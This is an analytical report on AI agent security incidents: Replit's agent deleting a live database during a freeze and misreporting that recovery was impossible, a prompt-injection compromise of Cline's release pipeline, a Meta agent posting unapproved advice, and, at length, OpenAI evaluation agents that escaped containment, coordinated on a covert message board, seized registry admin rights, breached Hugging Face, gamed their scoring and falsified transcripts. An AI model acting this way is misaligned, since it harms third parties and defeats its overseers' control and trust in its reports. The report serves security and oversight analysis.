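Training makes models more reliable. In a test of resistance to hostile instructions hidden in data, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. These results are good for a statistical defence, but an organisation that runs thousands of agents should expect some failures.

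The defence was much weaker when the instructions came from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to come from an authorised user, so there was nothing abnormal for the model to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the attack.

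Lists of forbidden commands are only slightly better than written rules. They score 1 in the scoring guide because an agent can get the same effect as a forbidden command by writing a short program. A policy engine, which evaluates the requested action however it is worded, scores 2. In the database example, the more reliable solution is an account that can't change the live database.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

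*Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by the container software company Docker, counts at least ten documented incidents across six coding tools by February 2026. The best known happened on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application there and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent deleted the production database, which held his live data, during the freeze.

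Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post reproduced by the news site LatestLY that an agent working "in development" had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The agent evidently had write access to the live database during development work, and the freeze was only an instruction.

The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the summary site Particle News. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Responders therefore need to check an agent's account of the damage against the system itself.

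Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to The Stack, he also promised staging environments (copies of a live system for testing changes) and said that users could already restore a whole project with one click. Replit also added a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. The database separation matters most because it removes the permission that the agent misused.

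### The unauthorised Cline release, February 2026

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up an automated job in which Claude read problem reports from the public and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and include instructions that the agent would read. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

The job's listed permissions let it read the code and edit problem reports but not change the code, and it ran on a temporary machine. However, it shared a file cache with the nightly job that published new releases. An outsider who hijacked the agent could use it to replace files in the cache, and the release job would later load them while it had access to the publishing keys. The keys were therefore within the agent's transitive reach, although they were not among its listed permissions.

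The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. Eight days later, an unknown party used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

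The damage was small. The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw; the program file was identical. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and harmless, which is slightly too reassuring, since *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* criticises its security and the people who received it had not asked for it. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, put the number of downloads at about 4,000.

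Cline released a clean version after about eight hours, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the token. It then compared every npm release since December with the source code, and traced its releases on other channels to authorised builds. The company could not clean its users' computers, so it told them how to remove OpenClaw. An organisation whose internal mirror delayed new releases by a day would have had time to see the warning.

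Cline now publishes to npm only through its build system, without any long-lived token, and each version carries a signed record of the build and source code it came from. Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, had observed that the old token apparently bypassed a trusted publishing process that Cline had already set up. Short-lived credentials add little protection while an old permanent one still works. Cline's procedure now also requires staff to test whether a cancelled credential has stopped working.

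### Meta's internal data exposure, March 2026

An agent at Meta caused harm even though the only system it changed was an internal discussion forum. The Information first reported the case, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer used the in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

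The advice was wrong, and when an employee followed it, sensitive company and user data became available to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours and that Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Meta said that no user data was "mishandled", and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

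Meta's spokesperson told reporters that the agent, which headlines called "rogue", "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the exposure by checking further. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) also reports an employee's statement that other security issues made the incident worse. It therefore seems wrong to attribute the whole exposure to the agent.

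Still, the only permission the agent needed was to post on the forum. People evidently expected the engineer's approval, but the forum did not require it. Requiring it might not have helped if the engineer had read the answer and found it plausible. The employee who acted on the answer had the access that the agent lacked, and no sandbox around the agent would have restricted that employee.

### What an organisation can undo

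No agent broke out of its sandbox in any of these cases. Replit's agent used a database connection it already had, and Meta's posted on a forum where it was allowed to post. At Cline, the publishing keys could be reached through a cache that the jobs shared by design, and npm accepted the release because the token was valid. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented any of this. Narrower permissions would have helped at Replit and Cline. Beyond that, the outcome depended on what people could reverse.

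TechRadar's article criticises the taxonomy because none of its seven layers covers what happens after containment fails. The table below lists the usual remedies.

| Mistake | Remedy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered records | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup are missing |
| Bad edit to code | Return to an earlier version | Software already built from the edit |
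| Bad package release | Withdraw it and publish a clean version | Copies that people have installed |
| Exposed data | Close the access | Whatever people read or copied |
| Exposed key | Cancel and replace it | Anything done with it beforehand |

A backup restores data only to the point when it was made. If a company backs up its database every 24 hours, a restore can lose up to 24 hours of legitimate work from before the agent's mistake, plus any work done between the mistake and its discovery. More frequent backups reduce the first loss, but only faster detection reduces the second. The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, or it could delete them, as Replit's agent falsely claimed to have done.

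Staging copies prevent some mistakes from reaching live systems. If an agent deletes a test database, the organisation only has to recreate it. This works only if the agent's credentials are invalid on the live system, since otherwise the agent could connect to the wrong database and change live data. Staging also reveals only the faults that the copy reproduces. If the copy contains real customer data, an agent can leak it as easily as it could from the original.

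Companies can also make an agent's actions reversible. An agent can move files to a holding area instead of deleting them, propose a code change on a separate branch, or save a forum answer as a draft. Each gives people time to cancel the action easily. Cowork's no-delete setting has a similar purpose, though an agent with write access to a file can presumably still overwrite its contents.

The delay helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends, and only while the effects stay inside systems the organisation controls. For actions that affect anything outside those systems, such as publishing a package, the check has to come before the action, and something other than the agent has to enforce it.

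## Agents take over a package registry at OpenAI, April to early July 2026

In the Replit and Meta cases, the agents used only access they had been given. OpenAI's agents started the same way, saving files on a package registry they had permission to use. Within ten weeks, they had found flaws in the registry and given themselves administrator rights over it.

Most of what is public about this period comes from OpenAI. The company gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a technical report and a plainer summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It also commissioned the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier months is therefore OpenAI's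 own, although the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings at OpenAI's request.

### The environment as OpenAI designed it

OpenAI trained and tested its models in what it called a container-as-a-service environment. Each run got its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container, and they varied by workload. Some workloads were to have no internet access or tools. Others could browse through WebCache, an internal service that fetched web content under central controls.

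The containers fetched packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries because OpenAI wanted to reduce direct outside connections and make installation more reliable. One of these mirrors was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a registry product made by JFrog. It had an internet connection so that it could fetch packages.

Many workloads logged in to the registry with the same credential. In its list of events, OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential, which suggests it was only for downloading, yet agents used it to save files. OpenAI doesn't explain how. The credential may have carried more permissions than its name implied, or the agents may have relied on caching, in which a registry stores new material when someone requests it.

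A shared credential is convenient because nobody has to issue and cancel thousands of separate ones. But the registry's logs then show one user name for many runs, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls should address. The shared credential also meant that nobody could cancel one run's access to the registry without cutting off the others.

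The shared registry also connected the runs, although OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and only a fraction of tasks came with a tool for delegating work to other agents. Any file an agent saved on the registry could influence another agent that read it, even without running it. With $n$ runs on one registry, each run can reach the $n-1$ others, so there are $n(n-1)$ possible channels. For 1,000 runs that is 999,000, but a list of the network connections OpenAI permitted would show only 1,000 links to the registry.

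### The first notes

OpenAI's list of events begins on 20 April, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to the registry for the first time, as far as the company knows. OpenAI doesn't explain the write in the list, and the account in the main text of its technical report starts on 8 May. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the April file was a message.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet, and the task referred to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make the registry, one of the few tools it had, fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the registry.

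Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file it couldn't get. It saved a note on the registry reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its reasoning text, it rated the chance of an answer as low. On 13 May, other agents exploring the registry found notes like this and began adding their own, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the developer Simon Willison put together a timeline from the Black Hat talk. He at first wondered whether OpenAI really meant training rather than testing, but decided that it did because the speakers mentioned a reward signal. This matters for containment because training can carry a trick into later runs, while a trick found during a test is lost when the run ends unless the agent leaves a record of it. OpenAI doesn't say whether any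 agent was rewarded for these notes, but it did find that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents in what it describes as rare cases.

The notes also outlasted the training run that produced them. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, when the first note was 30 days old, and gave it access to the same registry. OpenAI had thus unintentionally given the new model access to what earlier agents had learned. This appears to be the model that OpenAI later named as the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion.

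### Two routes to the internet

On 26 May, agents reached the internet by two routes. At 18:24 UTC, agents got the registry to send a request to an outside address for them. They used a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a client make a server send requests that the server should refuse. The agent on 8 May had tried this and failed. This time, the agents had some help from information on the message board.

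Other agents went through WebCache, which their workload had permission to use. They found six Hugging Face user tokens that were already public and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and an agent used it to run a Google search for a file the task required. About an hour after their first write to Hugging Face, agents had a second relay running. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

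The WebCache episode involved a weakness like the one in Cowork's allowlist, because anyone with a Hugging Face account can also host a program there that forwards requests to other sites.

Agents found more ways to use the registry in June. On 4 June, one sent a request through it to what OpenAI calls an arbitrary destination. OpenAI describes the 26 May request in almost the same words, so it isn't clear how freely agents could choose addresses between those dates. On 12 June, an agent got the registry to send a request to the registry's own internal interface, which returned its version number. The reply revealed little, but internal interfaces often apply fewer checks to requests from their own machine than to requests from outside. On 17 June, agents exchanged messages on a second copy of the registry.

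### Administrator rights

The agents that took over the registry were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws and write working attacks on them. OpenAI wanted to know the full extent of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products. The agents were therefore good at finding flaws and had instructions to find them, but only in the software the test assigned.

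Early on 26 June, agents on the message board began sharing the exact form of the requests that had given other agents internet access. That evening, agents found a flaw in how the registry renewed access tokens and used it to get administrator rights, a type of attack called privilege escalation. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own, which would have remained even after the flaw was fixed.

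The agents then installed plugins, which are scripts that extend what the registry can do. Plugins can run commands on the server, and an administrator may legitimately install them. OpenAI's first confirmed case of agents running one is from 29 June. Until 4 July, agents kept posting commands, results and credentials on the board for others to use.

The token flaw was previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by keeping the registry up to date. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), which the vendor published on 27 July, also states that the flaws OpenAI reported were zero-days.

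### Permissions and flaws

The agents took some actions with permissions they already had, so calling everything they did a break-in would be misleading. The table separates these actions from those that needed a flaw in the registry, and lists a control that could have helped with each.

| Action | What it relied on | A control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving and reading notes | The shared credential, with no flaw | A separate registry for each run, or one that runs cannot write to |
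| Creating repositories and relays on Hugging Face | Permitted web access and other people's exposed tokens | A web service that only reads pages |
| Reaching the internet through the registry | Server-side request forgery | Limits on the registry's own connections |
| Becoming an administrator | Privilege escalation | No patch existed; a separate registry would have limited the damage |

OpenAI wanted the agents to stay isolated from one another, but nothing in the registry enforced that. A search for intruders could easily have missed the notes because the agents wrote each one with a valid credential, and patching would not have removed them.

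The notes also made the later break-ins easier, because once one agent had found a flaw, all of them could use it. Without the board, an agent could have used a flaw only during its own run, and the next agent would have had to find it again. An organisation could therefore be wrong to treat unauthorised communication as less urgent than unauthorised access, even if the messages look trivial.

### The missed warnings

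OpenAI had three chances to notice what was happening before it took the registry offline.

| Date | Sign | Who noticed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal team | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A port sweep, which is a search for services that accept connections, inside the research environment | A monitoring tool, then on-call responders | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
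| 4 to 5 July | A registry outage caused by heavy agent traffic, followed by the discovery of an unauthorised account and plugins | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI took the registry offline and revoked the agents' credentials |

Any explanation of why the earlier signs led to so little is partly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Still, each sign could plausibly have looked minor to someone who saw only that one.

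In May, the notes were mostly requests for files and other information, which seem harmless. Agents in training often find unintended shortcuts, and OpenAI describes fixing them as a constant effort. Unexpected internet access could also have looked like a configuration mistake, because some workloads had web access and the rules differed between them. OpenAI doesn't say which team made the observation or whom it told.

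The decision on 27 June is harder to defend. A port sweep from a hacking test could look like normal test activity, even though one from an office computer would alarm most security teams. But by then the responders had traced the activity to agents that were using the registry as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which ExploitGym called for.

The alert came the day after agents obtained administrator rights. Stopping the run would not have deleted the accounts the agents had created, and agents in other runs could still have read the board. But if staff had also inspected the registry, they could have found the unauthorised accounts eight days earlier than they did, possibly before agents first ran a plugin.

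The outage on 4 July probably looked like an overloaded server at first. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, after they noticed unusual activity while restoring the service. They took the problem seriously from then on, but treated it mainly as the compromise of one server, because the leaders responsible for detection and response, according to OpenAI, did not know about the message board or how significant the communication was.

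That gap is strange because on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. The team that noticed did know, but the information evidently didn't reach the people who had to decide what to do in July. The failure was therefore at least as much in passing information on as in detection, and more alerts of the same kind might not have helped.

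OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning text that models write before they act, on the evaluations involved in the July intrusion. It already used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the emails but dates them only to months before the models "went rogue", so they may not refer to the same tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes security concerns seriously. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

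Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the May observation and the June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day it says they "should have".

### The repairs of 5 and 6 July

After responders found the unauthorised accounts, they took the registry offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt registry was online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the time OpenAI gives for the security incident. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog the same day.

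Each of the main repairs addressed something the agents had done and depended on an assumption about what they would do next. OpenAI did not state these assumptions, but they follow from what the repairs left unchanged.

| Repair | What it removed | What it assumed about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the registry | The agents' accounts and plugins, along with their notes | They would have to start again from nothing |
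| Taking the shared credential out of new workloads | The login that agents had used to write notes and to gain administrator rights | They could do little to the registry without a login |
| Blocking the vulnerable paths | The known route to administrator rights | They would not find another flaw quickly |
| Restricting the types of request that agents could make | Some ways of misusing the registry | They could not misuse the types that remained |

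According to OpenAI, the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. Earlier reports of the Black Hat talk differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, wrote that OpenAI discovered the messages and then revoked the agents' ability to post them, and Willison lists deleting the messages as one of the company's steps. OpenAI's later account is more detailed and less flattering to the company, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, OpenAI removed the notes without deciding whether agents should be able to leave new ones.

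This would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary intruder, because the repairs closed the known hole and removed the accounts that would have let the intruder back in. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new registry failed, which was some early evidence that the repairs worked.

But rebuilding the registry didn't change the models that used it. OpenAI had trained the persistent research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were both available, so the model kept whatever it had learned from them. The rebuilt registry also still had its own internet connection, and many runs still shared it. Those two features had made the old registry useful to the agents.

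OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt registry.

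## How the agents adapted after the registry was rebuilt, July 2026

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt registry 46 hours and 50 minutes after it came online. An agent made the entry that OpenAI counts as the start of a new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, 62 hours and 45 minutes after the rebuild.

These intervals overstate how well the repairs held, because OpenAI had paused some of its evaluations in the meantime. The repairs held for at most a day once the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that evening, three hours before the first connection to the internet.

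The 16:01 entry was probably a test, not a message. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. At around 16:00 the agent found that it could create directories in the registry's cache, and at about 23:00 it used a directory name to ask other agents for help. By then, agents elsewhere in the registry had been exchanging messages by another method for five or six hours without PHASEONE10841 knowing. The rebuild had erased the old notes, but agents found two separate ways to leave new ones in one day.

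Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. They ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying server. They also obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of servers that one system manages, and started a highly privileged program in another. They went from one compromised machine to this level of access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's persistent research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

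An agent can keep what it learns about a control in three places, and rebuilding the registry cleared only one of them.

| Timescale | Where the agent keeps what it learned | What rebuilding the registry removes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | The text that the model reads before each action | Nothing |
| Across runs | Notes and files on a shared system | Whatever was on the registry |
| Through training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Nothing |

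### Within a run

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through flaws in the registry instead. When Hugging Face's automated checks blocked an upload or a connection, agents similarly changed the request and tried again.

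Many agents kept looking for other routes because their tasks had no legitimate solution. Each ExploitGym task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove the attack worked. Sometimes the flaw can't lead to the flag. In PHASEONE10841's task, the program discarded the output of the faulty code, so an attacker could gain nothing from it. The agent spent hours working this out before it asked others for help.

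OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the share of tasks that models had failed to solve. If both figures are roughly right, models reached some of the answers recorded as correct in OpenAI's records in ways the creators didn't intend.

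OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning limits, some far above those in its public products, and agents with higher limits took part in the message board more often. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents often turned to forbidden methods as a run went on. Shorter runs would probably have reduced the problem, but OpenAI needed long ones to measure the most its models could do.

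For an organisation that uses agents in ordinary work, the practical risk is an agent with a broken task and a large budget. An agent that can report failure and stop has less reason to search its surroundings. Agents in ExploitGym had little incentive to report failure and stop, because they expected to be scored on whether they had captured the flag.

### Across runs

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that followed the rebuild. The main message board grew quickly, and within three hours it held 1,188 messages from 53 agents. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

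The attack spread in the same way. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part, though most had discovered nothing about Hugging Face themselves.

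Agents also passed on unfinished work. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the newer agent then assigned hundreds of pieces of work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work from the newer agent, directly or through another agent.

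The agents learned some things that no agent could have learned in a single run. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board once scoring began, though they gained nothing from this themselves. Others tried risky changes to their own environments, knowing that a mistake could end their run. One agent announced such an experiment and never came back, and others posted warnings not to repeat it.

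Stopping a run doesn't erase its findings from the shared record, and even its disappearance can be useful information for other agents. The operator also has to remove that record and prevent agents from creating another.

The agents were not always well organised. One asked for objections to a risky step and waited about 40 seconds before going ahead. Several confidently predicted when their containers would next reset, and were wrong. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

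The agents also did not police one another effectively. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). Yet this was the agent that had found the credentials. Another agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority that could deal with them.

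### Through training

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of OpenAI's training, reinforces a forbidden solution as much as a clever one if both earn the same reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, copied the answer and received a positive reward.

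OpenAI reviewed the reasoning text from the training runs behind the persistent model. In one run, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and cheating in general also increased. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. OpenAI notes that this can be hard to distinguish from the resourcefulness it wants.

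The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in the run OpenAI examined, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept separate, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this change. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from legitimate training, in which agents use an official tool to divide up work and benefit from cooperating. Agents sometimes left notes on shared systems as a memory aid, or to test what a system would accept. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and started to reply.

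Agents may have rebuilt the message board so soon after OpenAI erased it because the persistent model had trained while the old board was in use. Its agents could therefore be more inclined to try the registry and look for one another, even if they didn't remember a particular message.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for adaptation within and across runs. It comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review, and OpenAI describes no comparison with a similar model trained without the board. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the new board, so training alongside the old one may not have been necessary. The split of about 95% to 5% is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs each model had. The outside investigators could not examine the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

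### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even without training or shared notes, a weakness that one agent would almost never find can be a serious problem when many agents look for it. Suppose each run has a probability $p$ of finding a gap in a control, and that $n$ runs are independent, meaning that one run's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that every run fails is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

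$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}200$, about the number of agents on the board, then $P = 1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$. The value of $p$ is an assumption for illustration.

| Independent runs | Chance that at least one finds the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Sharing matters even more than the number of attempts. If the 1,200 runs can't communicate, the expected number that can use the gap is $1{,}200 \times 0.001$, or 1.2. If one discovery immediately reaches all of them, the expected number is $1{,}200 \times 0.70$, or about 839. The chance that at least one run finds the gap is the same in both cases, but sharing lets about 700 times as many runs use it on average.

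By the same formula, each run's chance of success must be below about 1 in 23,400 to keep the chance of any success among 1,200 runs below 5%. A test of 1,000 attempts is too small to establish that, even if every attempt fails. Training can also raise each run's chance of success. If it doubles that chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success among 1,200 runs rises from 70% to 91%.

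Unlike agents, 1,200 copies of a fixed program all do the same thing when given the same input and conditions. If an engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the program contains a way past the control, running more copies leaves that chance at 0.1%. Thompson's altered compiler was dangerous, but running it more often didn't produce new kinds of attack. Agents' behaviour varies because they have different tasks and because a model normally picks each piece of its output partly at random.

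Assuming that runs are independent can make the formula's estimate too high or too low, though. Agents built on the same model share its blind spots, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise a gap, in which case each run has a 1% chance of finding it, and that otherwise no run ever will. The average chance per run is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs succeeds is only about 10%, because extra attempts don't help if the model can't recognise the gap.

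The formula can be too optimistic when agents communicate. Agents that share notes can avoid repeating one another's failed attempts, divide up the search and combine partial discoveries, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The July attack depended on this sharing. One agent contributed the credentials, another contributed a working copy of the first method, and others contributed the steps that followed.

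The agents' messages also spread a mistake. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the generated flags would have earned a perfect score. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

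Adding runs isn't dangerous by itself if the runs are separate and somebody notices the first success, but it becomes dangerous when a success can spread to other runs before anyone reacts. Organisations can limit either the number of runs or the contact between them, and limiting contact usually reduces useful work less.

### Altered records

A transcript records the model's reasoning text, its commands and their output from one run. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that agents had falsified part of the record. The falsified parts show output that the command did not produce, or a command other than the one that ran.

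The agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer they imagined, and at least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, such as replacing a harmless word in the output. They found no run in which an agent used the technique to hide a long series of actions, but they can't rule this out, because successful concealment would be hard to see and their search missed at least one real case. The 7% figure also comes from agents selected for their part in the message board or the attack, so it shouldn't be applied to the tens of thousands of other runs.

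OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears to contradict the investigators, who found false outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them.

The two statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. The investigators also found no successful case of this. Agents edited files inside their containers, but a separate logging system produced the transcripts. The transcripts contain false outputs because agents falsified what that system received, and it recorded its input accurately.

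If OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what the agents did, the statements conflict, at least for the transcripts the investigators saw. OpenAI may have meant other logs, but it doesn't say which ones its graders and monitors use. The question was partly theoretical in these evaluations, because OpenAI ran neither a scorer that read the transcripts nor a chain-of-thought monitor. OpenAI probably means only that the logs were intact. That offers little reassurance to someone who relies on transcripts to find out what happened, because an intact transcript can still be inaccurate.

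The agents' reasoning text remained more reliable than their outputs. Agents discussed their deceptions openly in it, and a search for agents planning to falsify their own reasoning found none. The transcripts also showed agents preparing the false outputs. A monitor that read the full transcripts could therefore have noticed the tampering, but one that checked only commands and outputs could have missed it. Records from outside the agent's environment, such as network logs, would provide an independent check. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues called for logs that the confined system could not control, a requirement the transcripts only partly met.

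### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat. Agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host answers to their tasks and went there to get them. This is a familiar form of reward hacking, and it fits the agents' early searches, which included requests for public material related to the tests.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

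| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives overlap. An agent might want another agent's transcript for the answer it contained or to see how the scorer had judged the attempt.

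The investigators' account seems more convincing for the attack as a whole, mainly because the agents could already generate their flags. They had little need to steal an answer, but believed they needed a way to make their own look legitimate. Each account can be true of some agents, or of the same agent at different times. Many had no clear plan and only hoped to find something useful.

The difference affects what an organisation should protect. If agents are looking for answers, removing the answers from places they can reach may be enough. If they are trying to find out how their work is judged, they have a reason to attack the scorer, the logs and any other system they think is involved, even if it isn't. Hugging Face was not involved, but some agents looked for signs that it hosted the programs they had to attack, and found none.

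### The limits of the investigation

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, and the later ones changed the findings considerably. The roughly 285 transcripts available at first covered less than half of the attack. The investigators learned of the altered outputs only on the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts.

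That larger collection appears to be nearly complete for its period. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and matched 99 to an agent in the collection, and 93 to the exact action that posted them. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset.

The investigation's scope was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The questions covered what the agents did, what they reasoned and how they worked together. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well it had investigated or whether its repairs would work. The investigators also couldn't run the persistent model, so they couldn't test how it would behave if, for example, every task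 were possible.

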